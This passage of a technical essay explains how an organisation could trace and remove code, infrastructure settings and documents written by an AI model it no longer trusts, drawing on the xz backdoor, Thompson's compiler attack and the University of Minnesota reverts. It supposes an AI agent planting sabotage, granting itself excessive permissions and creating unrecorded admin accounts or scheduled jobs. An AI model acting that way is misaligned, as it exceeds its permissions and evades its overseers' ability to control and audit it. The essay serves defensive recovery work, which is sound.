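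Restoring that version would also discard the work that people and other tools had done since. If the program has had 30,000 commits in those three years and the model made 6,000 of them, going back to the version before the model's first commit would also remove the other 24,000. Those would include security fixes, updates for new tax rules and corrections for problems that customers reported. The old program might not even be able to read the shop's current database, because the format of the sales records has changed.

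Code also lacks the clean separation between software and data that makes a server easy to replace. The shop can restore its price list without restoring a tampered program, but it can't easily separate the agent's rounding rule from Priya's tax rate when both are on the same line. Much of what the shop has learned and decided about its business over three years may exist only in the code.

Hugging Face's rule of rebuilding whatever was in doubt would take much more work to apply to source code. Replacing a healthy server takes little more than another copy of its image. If a team discards a sound function, someone has to work out what it did, rewrite it and test it, and may introduce a new bug. If the records of AI use are incomplete, most of the program could also be in some doubt.

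A clean rebuild can still work for some code. If the shop distrusts the package that prints invoices as PDFs, it can switch to another, provided the rest of the program uses only a few of the package's functions. A small tool with a clear description of what it should do is also a good candidate because a programmer can rewrite it without consulting the old code. The shop could then compare the two versions on real invoices before switching. Rebuilding the core of an old program is harder because the code may be the only complete description of what the program does.

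Rebuilding the servers would not get rid of the model's payment code, which the shop no longer trusts, because the shop would install it again with the rest of its program. SolarWinds could return to clean source code because the attackers had tampered with the build, but here the source code itself is suspect. The scripts that create the server images may also be suspect, if the model wrote those as well.

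## What counts as a trusted source to rebuild from?

To rebuild AI-written software, an organisation needs source code it has some reason to trust, because recompiling the same source reproduces whatever that source contains.

Engineers have worked for decades on the related problem of verifying that a running program matches its source code. They now have good ways to do this, but a match doesn't show that the source is safe. Linux distributions faced the harder problem of judging the source itself in 2024, when a trusted contributor to the compression tool xz turned out to be an attacker and they had to decide how much of the attacker's work to keep.

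### Thompson's compiler

The compiler that builds the shop's invoicing program is itself a program, built with an earlier compiler, which was built with an even earlier one. Sabotage anywhere in this chain can affect the invoicing program.

In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson described how he had changed a C compiler to recognise the Unix login program and make it accept either the real password or one he knew. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed this change, so he added a second one that recognised the compiler itself and inserted both changes whenever someone compiled it. He then compiled this version, installed it, and deleted both changes from the source. After that, compiling the clean source with the installed compiler still produced a sabotaged compiler, which produced a sabotaged login program.

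Thompson's moral was "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He added that no amount of checking source code would help, and that the same trick could work in other tools or in a processor's built-in instructions. According to *Trusting Trust*, a set of personal notes on the lecture, Thompson later confirmed that he had carried out the attack internally. Someone noticed that the compiler grew by one byte each time it compiled itself, and accidentally removed the sabotage by rebuilding the compiler from assembly code.

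### Checking one compiler with another

Taken literally, Thompson's moral would rule out nearly all software. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, offered a practical test for whether a compiler matches its source. In the simplest case, where a compiler normally compiles itself, the test works like this:

1. Compile the suspect compiler's source with an unrelated compiler. The result should behave as the source says, although its machine instructions will differ from the suspect's, because another compiler translated them.
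2. Use that result to compile the same source again. The translation now follows the suspect compiler's own rules, so the output should be identical to the suspect, bit for bit.

If the two files match, the suspect compiler corresponds to its source. The unrelated compiler can have other flaws, as long as it compiles this source correctly and doesn't contain the same sabotage. A mismatch is harder to interpret, because it can have an innocent cause.

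Wheeler tried the test on four compilers, including one that contained deliberate sabotage and GCC, a large, widely used compiler. The test requires detailed build records. Wheeler and a colleague couldn't recreate the Fedora distribution's copy of GCC because Fedora hadn't recorded enough about how it was made, so Wheeler built a new copy and checked it with Intel's compiler. The first results didn't match because GCC's build process was reusing part of an earlier build, although its documentation said it would recompile everything. After he corrected this, the files were identical.

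Wheeler says that a match doesn't show the source is harmless, and presents the test as a way to let reviewers concentrate on the source. He also warns of a "pop-up" attack, in which someone adds sabotage to version 2 of a compiler's source and deletes it from version 3. If the team uses version 2 to compile version 3, the sabotage can survive in the compiled program even though version 3's source no longer contains it. A reviewer who reads only the oldest and newest versions of the source will miss it.

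### Building the same file twice

Most people install programs that someone else has compiled, and cannot easily check what source went into them. A build is reproducible if anyone who uses the same source, tools and instructions gets exactly the same file. Independent people can then check whether a published program came from its stated source by rebuilding it and comparing the files.

Since May 9, 2026, software at Debian, a large Linux distribution, has kept new packages out of "testing", where the next release takes shape, if they can't be reproduced (Gevers, 2026, *bits from the release team*). It also blocks packages that used to be reproducible and no longer are. Maintainers can ask for exceptions.

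*reproduce.debian.net* (Levsen, 2026), a talk given the same day, reports attempts to recreate the packages Debian actually distributes. For ordinary PCs, 97.2% of packages in the next release matched, and 512 source packages did not. In the current stable release, 95.6% matched, but only 82.7% of its security updates did. The Reproducible Builds project runs a separate stress test that deliberately varies the build conditions, and in June it listed 95.4% of the next release's packages as passing. The first test is easier, but Gevers argues that it checks what users care about, which is whether anyone can reproduce the programs they run.

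A successful reproduction shows that the distributor didn't add anything between the source and the finished file. It doesn't rule out Thompson's attack, because two people using the same sabotaged compiler will get the same sabotaged program. It also doesn't reveal faults in the source, and Levsen's slides point out that insecure software remains insecure when built reproducibly.

### Starting from 357 bytes

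Another reply to Thompson is to stop relying on ready-made compilers. GNU Guix, a system for building and installing software, used to start its builds from about 250 MB of existing binaries, which the project called "practically non-auditable". In 2023, Guix's *The Full-Source Bootstrap* announced that a chain of more than 22,000 packages now starts from a program of 357 bytes.

This program turns pairs of hexadecimal digits into bytes. It is small enough for a person to check each byte against a commented text version, which is why Guix counts it as source code. It builds a slightly more capable tool, which builds another, and so on up to a simple C compiler that can start building the usual GNU tools. At every step after the first, the input is source that people can read.

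Guix has greatly reduced the amount of binary code where a backdoor like Thompson's could be hidden, but it still needs about 25 MB of existing software to run the process, as well as an operating system and a processor. People also have to trust the source code of every program along the way. If an AI wrote a harmful line in one of the 22,000 packages, Guix would build the package with that line in it.

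Once the shop has found source code it trusts, these methods can show that the till runs that code, but they can't help the shop choose it.

### The xz backdoor

The attacker in the xz case used the name Jia Tan and spent more than two years gaining the project's trust. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) dates Tan's first patch to October 29, 2021. The second patch fixed an apparent problem with reproducible builds. Tan went on to make many useful contributions. Meanwhile, accounts that were probably fake complained about slow progress and pressed the maintainer, Lasse Collin, to share control. Collin replied that xz was an unpaid hobby project and that Tan might take on a bigger role. By December 30, 2022, Tan could change the project's code directly.

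Tan added the backdoor on February 23, 2024, nearly 28 months after the first patch. It was in binary files that looked like test data, which nobody would expect to be readable. The next day Tan released version 5.6.0, whose download contained a modified build script that wasn't in the project's repository. According to the public disclosure on the Openwall (2024) mailing list, this script used the test files to change how xz's library was built. On Debian, Ubuntu and Fedora, the program that accepts remote logins loads that library, so the backdoor could let the attacker run commands on a machine without logging in.

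A reproducible build would not have exposed the backdoor, because anyone who rebuilt the official download would have reproduced it. Comparing the download with the repository would have shown an extra script, but projects routinely add such scripts to a release. Arch Linux switched to building from the repository, which avoided that modified script but left the hidden code in the test files.

Andres Freund discovered the backdoor and reported it privately on March 28. Debian went back to version 5.4.5 that day, and the news became public the next day. On March 30, Debian stopped building packages so it could reinstall its build machines, in case the backdoor had affected them too.

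Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, went further. Zemczak (2024), in *Noble Numbat Beta milestone delayed (xz/liblzma security update)*, announced that it would discard all packages built for the coming release since February 26 and rebuild them on newly created build machines, which moved the beta from April 4 to April 11. Ubuntu said the links between packages were too complicated to be sure which ones were affected. It also said the library never reached the daily test versions of the system, although Watson (2024), in *xz backdoor*, wrote that it had briefly entered the release's package collection.

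Progress Linux, a small distribution, searched its systems, code and packages and found no sign of a compromise. It still wiped its servers and started again from a new machine that had never been on a network.

Ubuntu's rebuild caused a week's delay and removed any doubt about its compiled packages. This worked because xz was the only package whose source Ubuntu had reason to doubt. A fresh build machine didn't help with xz because the source itself was suspect.

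### Choosing a version of xz

Debian chose version 5.4.5, which predated the backdoor but came out while Tan was helping to run the project. In Debian's *consider downgrading xz-utils further*, a member of the team called that choice an emergency stop-gap and noted that nobody yet knew everything the hidden code did or whether there was more of it. In *Linux xz issue*, Keith Thompson (2024) quotes Achim Gratz raising the same objection to 5.4.6, which many people were installing as a replacement.

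One proposal was to go back to a version from before Tan's involvement. jpluimers (2024), in *XZ 5.6.x are backdoored and present in many systems*, quotes a Debian bug report that suggested version 5.3.1. But according to the report, Debian would have to add later security fixes again, and at least three other packages needed functions that 5.3.1 didn't have. One of those packages was dpkg, the program that installs Debian's packages.

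The missing fix corrected a flaw in how a search tool handled malicious file names. Launchpad's *xz-utils 5.2.5-2.1 source package in Ubuntu* dates Debian's patch for it to April 10, 2022, two months after Collin had merged the first commit under Tan's email address. Any version entirely free of Tan's work would therefore have lacked the fix unless someone added it, as Debian had done with the older version 5.2.5. The missing functions were probably the bigger obstacle.

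It wasn't clear who had made some of the candidate releases. Open Build Service's *Revisions of xz* records that openSUSE chose 5.4.2 as the last release Collin had signed, but according to the timeline, Tan built 5.4.2 and Collin's last was 5.4.1. Writing as Larhzu in *xz backdoor*, Collin later stated that he had created every release file that bore his signature, so checking a file's signature should settle who made it.

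| Version | Reason to trust it | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 5.3.1 | Debian's bug report proposed it as free of Tan's changes | Lacks a security fix and functions that dpkg needs |
| 5.4.1 | Collin's last release, according to the timeline | Includes some of Tan's commits |
| 5.4.2 | Gentoo and openSUSE went back to it | Tan's first release, according to the timeline |
| 5.4.5 | Predates the backdoor | Tan was helping to run the project |
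| 5.6.2 | Came after Collin had removed the backdoor | Includes the work by Tan that Collin decided to keep |

In the end Debian moved forward. Its changelog shows that it adopted 5.6.2 on June 15, 2024, 79 days after the emergency step back.

Collin also reviewed Tan's commits one by one and published his conclusions on the website of Tukaani, the group that maintains xz. He judged most of them sound. Some had ordinary bugs, which he or others had fixed. Besides the backdoor, he flagged a dot Tan had placed at the start of a line in a build file. The dot stopped the build from detecting a Linux security feature, so xz went without that protection.

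This is the best precedent for restoring trust in source code, but it had several advantages that a company recalling an AI's work would probably lack. The suspect commits mostly had one name on them, the most important ones spanned about 16 months, and Collin, the reviewer, had known the code for years. Even so, he skipped the folder of GitHub settings. He had also often discussed, edited or approved the work he was reviewing, so his review wasn't fully independent.

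### A version from before any AI

The invoicing shop faces the same kind of choice. Suppose it began using AI tools in 2023, adopted model 4.2 in 2026, and learns in 2029 that the model can't be trusted.

The shop's last version from 2022 contains none of its own AI-written code. If the shop no longer trusts any AI tools, this is the only version it can restore without first deciding which AI work is safe. But this version lacks the last seven years of fixes, and a program that the shop first wrote in 2024 has no such version.

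Outside packages make this harder. If the shop combines its 2022 code with the current PDF package, it may bring in AI-written code from that package's developers. If it uses the 2022 package, it gets any flaws found since. Each year, people find more flaws, and other software changes in ways the old program can't work with, as happened with 5.3.1 and dpkg. After a few years, the old version is probably more useful for comparison than for running.

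### The last version before one model

If the shop distrusts only model 4.2, it can go back to a version from early 2026 and keep three years of earlier AI-assisted work. As with a hijacked agent, this works best when the shop discovers the problem quickly, because it also loses whatever people and other tools have added since that version.

The date also depends on the reason for distrust. An accident in training model 4.2 might not affect model 4.1, but a problem with the company that made them might affect both. The xz investigators also had trouble settling on a date. Tan released the backdoor in late February 2024, but Debian's security notice, which appears in Launchpad's *Sync xz-utils 5.6.1-1 (main) from Debian unstable (main)*, listed versions from February 1 as compromised. Collin found a commit from January that prepared for the backdoor. The shop should therefore keep several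 older versions until the investigation ends, in case the first date it chooses is too late.

Version numbers can also mislead, because software teams often add fixes to old releases that customers still use. Tan's changes went into older release lines of xz as well as the newest. Version 3.2 of the shop's invoicing software may sound older than model 4.2 but still contain a fix that the model wrote last month. A commit's date and history are more reliable than a version number.

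### The parts that people have checked

The shop could instead keep the current code that people have reviewed closely, whoever wrote it, and replace the rest. This preserves recent work and doesn't depend on complete AI labels. But an ordinary approval isn't enough. Collin is recorded as having committed the change with the hidden dot, and the timeline suggests he probably missed the dot. He was much better placed to judge Tan's work once he knew to look for sabotage.

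A review also goes out of date as the code changes. Suppose 3% of the reviewed files change each month without another close review. After three years, only about a third will be unchanged. Even those may be unsafe if they call functions elsewhere that have changed. Some reviewers will have left, so nobody may remember what they checked. The reviewed files are also unlikely to form a working program on their own, so the shop still needs a source for the missing parts.

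### A specification

If the shop has a specification, which describes what the program must do, someone can rewrite the program without using any of the old code. This can restore trust only if people wrote the specification or checked it independently. If model 4.2 also wrote the manual, a programmer who follows it could reproduce the model's mistakes.

The main weakness of a specification is what it leaves out. Suppose the shop's specification dates from 2023 and says only to add 20% tax. The shop later decided to round totals so they would match the card terminal, but recorded this only in the code and a commit message. A new program that follows the specification will bring back the unrounded totals. Each such decision makes the specification less complete unless someone updates it at the time. If the shop asks another AI to write the new version, the shop also needs a reason to trust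 that model.

### Using an old version as a reference

Even without running an old version, the shop can compare the current code with the version from early 2026 and set aside lines that haven't changed, since model 4.2 can't have written them. Those lines could still behave differently if the model changed something they depend on, but reviewers would have much less to read. Collin reviewed xz in a similar way, keeping the current code and examining what Tan had added.

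If the model was in use for only a few weeks, going back to a version from before then is usually simpler. If the recall covers three years, I expect most organisations would do better to start with the current code, review what has changed, and rewrite the parts that nobody can check with confidence. In either case, they should compile the result with tools that the suspect model didn't maintain. Otherwise something like Wheeler's pop-up attack could put the sabotage back.

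An organisation can make a later recall easier by saving a complete copy of its software just before it adopts a new model. The copy should include the source code, outside packages, tests and specification. It should also include the exact tools and settings used to build the software, because someone may be unable to recreate a program without them, as Wheeler found with Fedora. The organisation should keep the copy where the new model can't change it.

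## Can one author's changes be removed without breaking later work?

A team can usually remove one author's changes safely if nobody has built on them. Once other people have edited that code, called it or saved data with it, the team also has to repair whatever the removal breaks, and git warns about only some of that damage. In 2021, the Linux kernel maintainers set out to undo every change from one university, but after two weeks of review they kept most of them.

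### How a revert fails

A revert undoes an old commit's changes in the current files, as in the earlier tax example. Git compares only text, so it can detect whether those lines have changed since the commit, but not whether the program still needs them.

Suppose the shop's agent writes this function in April, in a file called `pricing.py`, to take 10% off orders over $100:

```
def discount(total):
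    if total > 100:
        return total * 0.9
    return total
```

In May a customer with an order of exactly $100 complains, and Priya changes `>` to `>=`. In June Tom edits `receipt.py` so that each receipt uses `discount` to show how much the customer saved. Then the shop decides to remove the agent's commit.

Git tries to delete the four lines, finds that Priya has changed one of them, and reports a conflict. Priya resolves it by deleting the whole function. The revert now looks finished, but Tom's receipt code still calls the deleted function. Git gives no warning, because the agent's commit never touched `receipt.py`. In some languages the next build would fail and point to the problem, but in Python the shop might not notice until someone prints a receipt.

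Without Priya's edit, the revert would have caused no conflict but would still have broken the receipts. A clean revert shows only that nobody has since changed those lines or the ones next to them.

A changed data format is even harder to notice. If the agent's commit had also started storing prices in cents, the old code would build and run after the revert, but it would read a stored price of 1250 as $1,250 instead of $12.50. The shop would have to correct the stored prices separately.

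The shop could avoid the conflict by reverting all three commits, newest first. The lines would then be exactly as each commit left them when it was reverted, but the shop would lose Priya's correction and Tom's receipts. To keep their work, someone has to write a new `discount` function to replace the agent's code. If nobody had committed anything after the agent, one command would have been enough.

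The number of later commits matters for the same reason. If each one has a 1% chance of editing the lines the agent wrote, the chance that at least one has done so is 18% after 20 commits, 63% after 100 and 95% after 300. A team removing many commits by the same agent should start with the newest, because the agent has probably edited its own earlier work.

Squash merges can lose AI labels, but they make reverting simpler because one command undoes a whole pull request. The command also removes anything a person contributed to that pull request.

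### The University of Minnesota's commits

From 2018 to 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota sent the Linux kernel roughly 400 bug fixes, mostly in connection with papers on finding bugs. In August 2020, some of the researchers tested whether maintainers would accept "hypocrite commits", their term for patches that looked helpful but introduced a flaw. The Linux Foundation Technical Advisory Board's *Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident* (2021) identifies five patches sent under two invented names, George Acosta and James Bond. The researchers said one of the five was a genuine fix, sent under a false name because the developer had already set up his computer for the experiment.

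Maintainers accepted one of the five and rejected or ignored the rest. The one they accepted was correct because the researchers, who had meant to break that part of the kernel, had misunderstood how it worked.

The paper about the experiment drew complaints that the researchers had experimented on people without their consent. After seven months of silence, the group sent several new, poor patches in April 2021. Greg Kroah-Hartman suspected another experiment, which the researcher denied, and asked maintainers to reject everything from the university.

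On April 21, Kroah-Hartman (2021), in *[PATCH 000/190] Revertion of all of the umn.edu commits*, proposed 190 reverts, ordered roughly from newest to oldest, across 204 files. He wanted to remove the commits first and put back any valid ones after a review, because "it's better to be safe". Another 68 commits needed manual review. Some couldn't be reverted because other developers had already reverted or fixed them, which he took as proof that the university's submissions were "almost universally wrong".

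Within about nine hours, other developers had asked Kroah-Hartman to leave 24 of the 190 commits alone, according to a message he quoted in *revert series of umn.edu commits* (2021). Pavel Machek (2021), replying to the original proposal, pointed out that the paper described only three deliberately bad patches. The researchers had sent those from Gmail and said they had kept them out of the kernel. Kroah-Hartman had selected commits by their university email addresses, so his 190 reverts included none of the patches from the experiment that had caused the distrust.

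The mass revert did not go ahead as proposed. Ted Ts'o explained in a comment under LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021) that the reverts went through normal review, and that Kroah-Hartman dropped any revert whose original commit proved valid.

He also returned to the commits that git couldn't revert automatically, which he now counted as 79. On April 29, Kroah-Hartman (2021), in *[PATCH 0/7] Second set of revertion of all of the umn.edu commits*, reported that only seven could still be reverted. For the other 72, someone had already fixed the problem, deleted the file, or changed the code so much that the original commit no longer mattered.

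The Board widened the search to the authors' other email addresses, including some from before and after their time at Minnesota. The University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) later added an address the Board had missed, which a visiting student had used to send four patches. In all, the reviewers examined 435 commits:

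| Finding | Commits | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 349 | 80.2% |
| Faulty and in need of fixing | 39 | 9.0% |
| Faulty, but already fixed or reverted | 25 | 5.7% |
| No longer relevant, because the code had gone | 12 | 2.8% |
| Older than the research group | 9 | 2.1% |
| Removed at the author's request | 1 | 0.2% |

The 39 "faulty" commits include the one commit from the experiment that maintainers had accepted. The Board considered that change valid but wanted it removed because its author had used a false name.

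Kroah-Hartman (2021), in *[PATCH 00/69] "Revert and fix properly" patch series based on umn.edu re-review*, describes the final set of changes, which had seven plain reverts and 31 pairs, each reverting a bad fix and adding a correct one. By May 13 he had merged all but a few, which other developers had asked him to drop. TechRadar's *More than 80 Linux devs called on to help to fix 'mess'* quotes him thanking the more than 80 developers who had helped.

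### What a blanket removal would have cost

If the maintainers had removed all 435 commits, they would have lost about nine correct ones for every one that still needed fixing. Some of the correct ones protected users. Kroah-Hartman's second set included a revert of a check in the kernel's network code that, according to its comment, guarded against a malicious user changing data after the kernel first read it. The Board later listed the check as correct. Reverting it would have reopened a weakness already described in the public history.

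Even when a commit was faulty, simply reverting it was often a poor fix. One of the university's patches made a serial port driver report an error that the old code had ignored. But the patch didn't undo an earlier step of the driver's setup, so the error could lead to a crash. Reverting the patch alone would only have restored the original bug. Kroah-Hartman kept the revert and said he would fix the problem properly.

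Two LWN readers disagreed about what he should have done. One thought a project should immediately revert anything suspicious until someone clears it, because its first duty is to its users. The other replied that nobody can blindly revert 400 patches going back to 2018. The first reader's rule makes sense for changes made last week, because few people rely on them yet and everyone still remembers the old version. For fixes that had been in the kernel for up to three years, the rule would have exposed users to known bugs to protect them from sabotage that the reviewers didn't find.

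The review also didn't compare the 435 commits with similar ones from other contributors, so it isn't clear that a 9% rate of unfixed faults was unusual. Jason Gunthorpe (2021), another kernel developer, thought the quality of the patches was "as expected" from people who rely on analysis tools, since they often lack specialist knowledge of the kernel and can rarely test their changes. An organisation that audits a model's work should review some human-written code in the same way, or it could mistake its normal rate of bugs for evidence against the model.

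Removing the suspect commits from the kernel was easier than removing a coding agent's work would be, because the commits were small and came from a handful of people with known email addresses. The 190 reverts changed 1,132 lines in total, about six each. Most of the original commits had fixed a missing check or a leak inside an existing function, so other code didn't call anything they had added. This probably explains why git could still revert about 70% of them automatically. Coding agents also write whole features, which other people then build on.

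### How much people change AI-written code

A single changed line is enough to make a revert conflict, so most reverts could conflict even if most lines are never changed. In the survival study by Rahman and colleagues, later changes touched 24.1% of the lines written by supervised assistants. If those changes were spread at random, 94% of ten-line commits would contain at least one. Real edits tend to cluster, so the true share is probably between 24% and 94%.

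Rahman and colleagues also cite a study by Xia and Miller, who tracked lines of code in 182 projects. At any given time, lines written by agents were 1.11 times as likely to disappear as lines written by people, a difference small enough to be due to chance. But agents' code received more bug fixes, which would complicate a revert, and a careless revert could remove those fixes along with the agent's work.

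Other developers may not change AI-written code for several weeks. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied 12,749 commits containing code whose comments credited an AI tool, and compared them with earlier human commits from the same projects. The two groups differed little after seven days. Over 30 and 90 days, the AI-involved code had more edits by more people, mostly because a minority of commits needed repeated attention. It took 28.28 days for a second developer to change the AI-involved code, compared with 11.23 days for the human code.

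If that delay is typical, a company that discovers a problem within two or three weeks will often find that only the person who submitted the code has worked on it since. However, Mao and colleagues took all their human commits from before each project's first known use of AI, so some of the difference could come from changes in the project or its team. ChatGPT was also the most common tool in their sample, and code pasted from a chatbot may have a different history from code that an agent commits itself.

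People also change agents' work during review. Horikawa and colleagues cite a study in which 45.1% of merged Claude Code pull requests underwent further changes, including bug fixes and adjustments to fit the project's conventions. The figure appears to cover changes made between the opening of a pull request and its merge, though Horikawa and colleagues describe them in one passage as revisions after merging. Changes made before the merge wouldn't cause a conflict, because they are part of what the team merged, but reverting the pull request would remove the reviewers' corrections as well as the agent's code.

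Horikawa and colleagues mention another study that found people made most of the later changes to agent-generated files. So when a revert conflicts with later work, that work will often be a person's, and the company would usually want to keep it.

### Copies and rewrites

Git's blame tool normally shows who last changed a line, but it can skip simple edits to find an earlier author. It can ignore changes in spacing and any commits that the team lists, such as one that only reformatted a file. It can also trace lines that someone moved or copied from another file, if the text is still nearly the same.

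Refactoring reorganises code without changing what it does, but it often changes the text. Suppose Tom copies `discount` into the till program and renames its variables, and Priya later translates it into JavaScript for the shop's website. The shop now has three versions of the agent's rule, and reverting the agent's commit would change only the original. If the agent was wrong to use 10%, the other two would still be wrong, and nothing in git would connect Priya's version to the agent. The shop could find all three by testing what its programs do, for example by checking the price each one gives for a $150 order.

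Survival studies have the same limitation. They would count a line as gone once Priya rewrote it, even if her version followed the same rule. The share of surviving lines can therefore understate how much of a model's work is still in use.

Copying may be no worse a problem in AI-written code than in human code. Mao and colleagues found that 14.29% of lines in the AI-generated code duplicated other code, compared with 27.57% in the human code, and most of the difference came from copies in other files. But their comparison could easily have missed a copy rewritten as thoroughly as Priya's.

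### When to revert, disable, isolate or replace

A team that can't safely revert suspect code has other ways to deal with it:

| Method | Best for | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Revert the commit | Recent, small changes that little else depends on | Later code may still need what the revert removes |
| Disable it with a switch | Features the organisation can do without for a while | The code is still there and may run another way |
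| Isolate it | Necessary code that does one narrow job | It can still produce wrong results |
| Replace one module at a time | Central code that much of the program depends on | The old code stays in use until the new code is ready |

A switch is a setting that makes the program skip a feature. If `discount` has one, the shop can turn the function off within minutes, and back on just as quickly if a review clears it. Customers would pay full price in the meantime, which is tolerable, but the shop couldn't switch off its payment code in the same way. If the shop suspects sabotage, it should check that the switch stops the code from running, especially if the suspect model wrote the switch.

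Isolation lets the code keep working but limits what it can reach. The PDF package only needs to receive an invoice and return a file, so the shop could run it as a separate program with no internet access and no permission to read the customer database. Hidden code would then have little to steal and nowhere to send it. Isolation wouldn't help much with a function that calculates tax, where the harm would come from a wrong answer, so the shop would have to check the answers as well.

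Replacing one module at a time takes the longest but preserves the most work. A person first writes down what the rest of the program sends to the module and what the module must return, then writes a new module that accepts the same requests. The team moves the program over to the new module in stages and can delete the old one once nothing uses it. If the new `discount` function has the same name and accepts the same input, Tom's receipts will work unchanged.

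If the two modules give different answers when the team compares them before switching, someone who knows the shop's pricing rules has to decide which answer is right. The team shouldn't assume the new module is wrong, because that would treat the suspect code as correct.

A company might use all four methods in the same recall. The shop, for example, could turn off discounts and cut off the PDF package's internet access on the first day, revert the agent's commits from the past week on the second, and spend the next few months replacing the payment code. The old payment code will keep handling customers' money until then, so the shop should have someone compare its totals with the bank's records every day.

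## How are AI-written documents and system settings traced and replaced?

Git records the history of the shop's payment code, but many of the settings and documents an agent produces never enter git. A team traces settings by comparing the running system with a written description of what it should be, then listing whatever the description leaves out. To trace documents, the team needs edit histories and people who can check the text against its sources. Some effects of the AI's work will remain after its settings and documents are replaced, and the team has to correct those separately.

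### Settings that come from a file

Many teams describe their servers, networks and databases in text files, and a tool creates whatever the files describe. Engineers call this infrastructure as code. The shop's file might include this:

```
database "sales"
    backups:   every night
    open to:   till, website
```

If the file is in git, the shop can label, search and revert an agent's changes to it, as it can with any other code. If the agent had added `test-laptop` to the last line, the shop could delete the word and run the tool again to remove the access.

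This stops working when someone changes the running system without changing the file. Suppose the agent was fixing an urgent fault and used the cloud provider's control panel to give the laptop access to the database. The file still lists only the till and the website, but the laptop can connect too. Engineers call this mismatch "drift". The tool can find it by comparing the file with the live database, and running the tool again will usually restore the setting in the file.

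However, these tools generally check only the items they manage. If the agent also used the control panel to create a new administrator account, the tool may have no record of it and report no drift. The shop would have to get a list of every account, server and database from the cloud provider and look for anything that isn't described in a file.

Reverting a declaration can also do more damage than reverting ordinary code. Say the agent's commit in April added a database for loyalty points, and 8,000 customers now have balances in it. If the shop reverts that commit, the file no longer lists the database, so the tool may delete it along with the balances. Many tools can show their planned changes first, and someone should check that list for deletions before approving it.

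### What a redeployment leaves behind

Rebuilding every server from a clean image wouldn't remove the agent's administrator account, because the account belongs to the cloud provider's system and isn't stored on a server. Several other items can survive in the same way:

| Item | Can a file recreate it? | What the team has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Server and network settings | Yes, if the file is complete and trusted | Review the file, then run the tool again |
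| Scheduled jobs | Only the declared ones | Search each machine and online service for others |
| Accounts and permissions | Only the declared ones | List them all and find a person who can explain each one |
| Keys and passwords | No | Issue new ones and cancel the old ones |
| Database structure | Yes, but without the data | Write a new change that corrects the old one |
| Database contents | No | Correct them from backups and other records |

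Excessive permissions are easy to overlook because they don't cause errors. For example, an agent that couldn't read one folder may have given itself access to all of them because that was the quickest fix.

Scheduled jobs can stay hidden for longer. A month of careful monitoring might not reveal a job that the agent set to run on the last day of the tax year. The shop has to search the schedule for such jobs instead of waiting for them to run.

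Replacing keys stops anyone from using the old ones, but it can also stop the shop's own programs. If the till and the backup script share a key, and Priya remembers only the till, the backups will fail when she cancels the key. A list of what uses each key would prevent this, but it takes time to make. If the shop suspects sabotage, it should probably cancel the key at once and accept some failures.

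Cloud providers keep logs of who created or changed each item, and these are often the best way to trace an agent's settings. As in git, anything the agent did through Priya's account will look like her work. Many services delete these logs after a few months unless the customer arranges to keep them, so a three-year recall would have to rely on the inventory for older changes.

### Database changes

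Teams usually change a database's structure with a migration, a script that runs once and converts the existing data. Some migrations come with a second script to undo them, but that script can't bring back information the first one discarded.

Suppose the agent wrote a migration in May that combined customers' first names and surnames into a single field and deleted the two original fields. The shop can easily recreate the fields, but it can't always restore their contents. "Mary Ann Smith" could have been stored as "Mary" and "Ann Smith" or as "Mary Ann" and "Smith".

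Restoring the database from a May backup would recover the original names but lose every order since. A better repair is a forward correction, a new migration that fixes the current data. The shop could copy older customers' names from the backup, automatically split the simple two-word names of newer customers, and ask the remaining customers for their names when they next order.

Wrong amounts also need to be corrected with new entries. If the agent's discount rule overcharged 600 customers, the shop should leave the original sales in its accounts and add 600 refunds, because the customers did pay those amounts. If the shop changed the old records, they would no longer match the bank's. The shop has to fix the rule first, or it will keep overcharging customers.

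### Why documents are harder to check

A wrong document doesn't produce an error message. Suppose the agent wrote in the staff manual that customers have 14 days to return an item, when the shop's policy is 30. The page opens normally, and new staff start refusing valid returns. A test can catch this only if someone has recorded the real policy elsewhere and compares the two.

A shared word processor may record who made each edit and when, but text pasted from a chatbot will appear under the name of the person who pasted it, as with code.

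Deleting the manual wouldn't bring back the customers whose returns the staff refused, and the staff would still remember the 14-day limit. Similarly, if the shop signed a three-year contract because an AI-written report recommended one supplier, withdrawing the report wouldn't end the contract. The shop has to find out who acted on the report, decide whether they would have chosen differently without it, and see what it can still change. This is much easier if the meeting minutes mention the report.

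Wrong text can also spread through other AI systems. Many companies use assistants that look up internal documents before answering, and such an assistant could repeat the 14-day rule in hundreds of replies. *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* (Huang et al., 2026) raises a similar concern that systems that retrieve facts from Wikipedia may become less effective if AI-written text contaminates it. After correcting the manual, the shop should also check that its assistant isn't still using a stored copy of the old one.

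### How much AI text Wikipedia receives

Wikipedia offers the best public example of people removing AI-written documents on a large scale. It has better records than most companies, because anyone can see what each account added to an article and when. Volunteers set up WikiProject AI Cleanup in 2023 to find and remove poor AI-generated text from the English edition.

Estimates of how much AI-written text Wikipedia contains depend heavily on what researchers count. For *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff used two AI-text detectors, set to flag only 1% of articles from before the release of GPT-3.5. They found that about 5% of roughly 3,000 articles created in August 2024 were AI-generated. At a 1% false-alarm rate, about 30 of the roughly 150 flagged articles could be false alarms. They treat their result as a minimum because detectors also miss AI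 text. Huang et al. looked at articles more broadly and estimated an impact of about 1% in some categories.

By late 2025, Wikipedia edits by accounts blocked for using language models were doubling about every 100 days, according to a graph in The Signpost (2025), Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper. At that rate they would grow more than twelvefold in a year. Some of the growth may have come from editors getting better at catching AI users, and the count may include edits those accounts made without AI.

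Wikipedia's clean-up depends on volunteers, and their number isn't growing. The Signpost (2026) reported in April that the number of active administrators, the volunteers who can delete pages and block accounts, had fallen to a record low of 411. Administrators do many jobs besides removing AI text, so the count doesn't measure the effort spent on it. But in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*, an editor describes people "being overwhelmed" by reports of problems with language models.

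### Wikipedia's rules for deleting AI text

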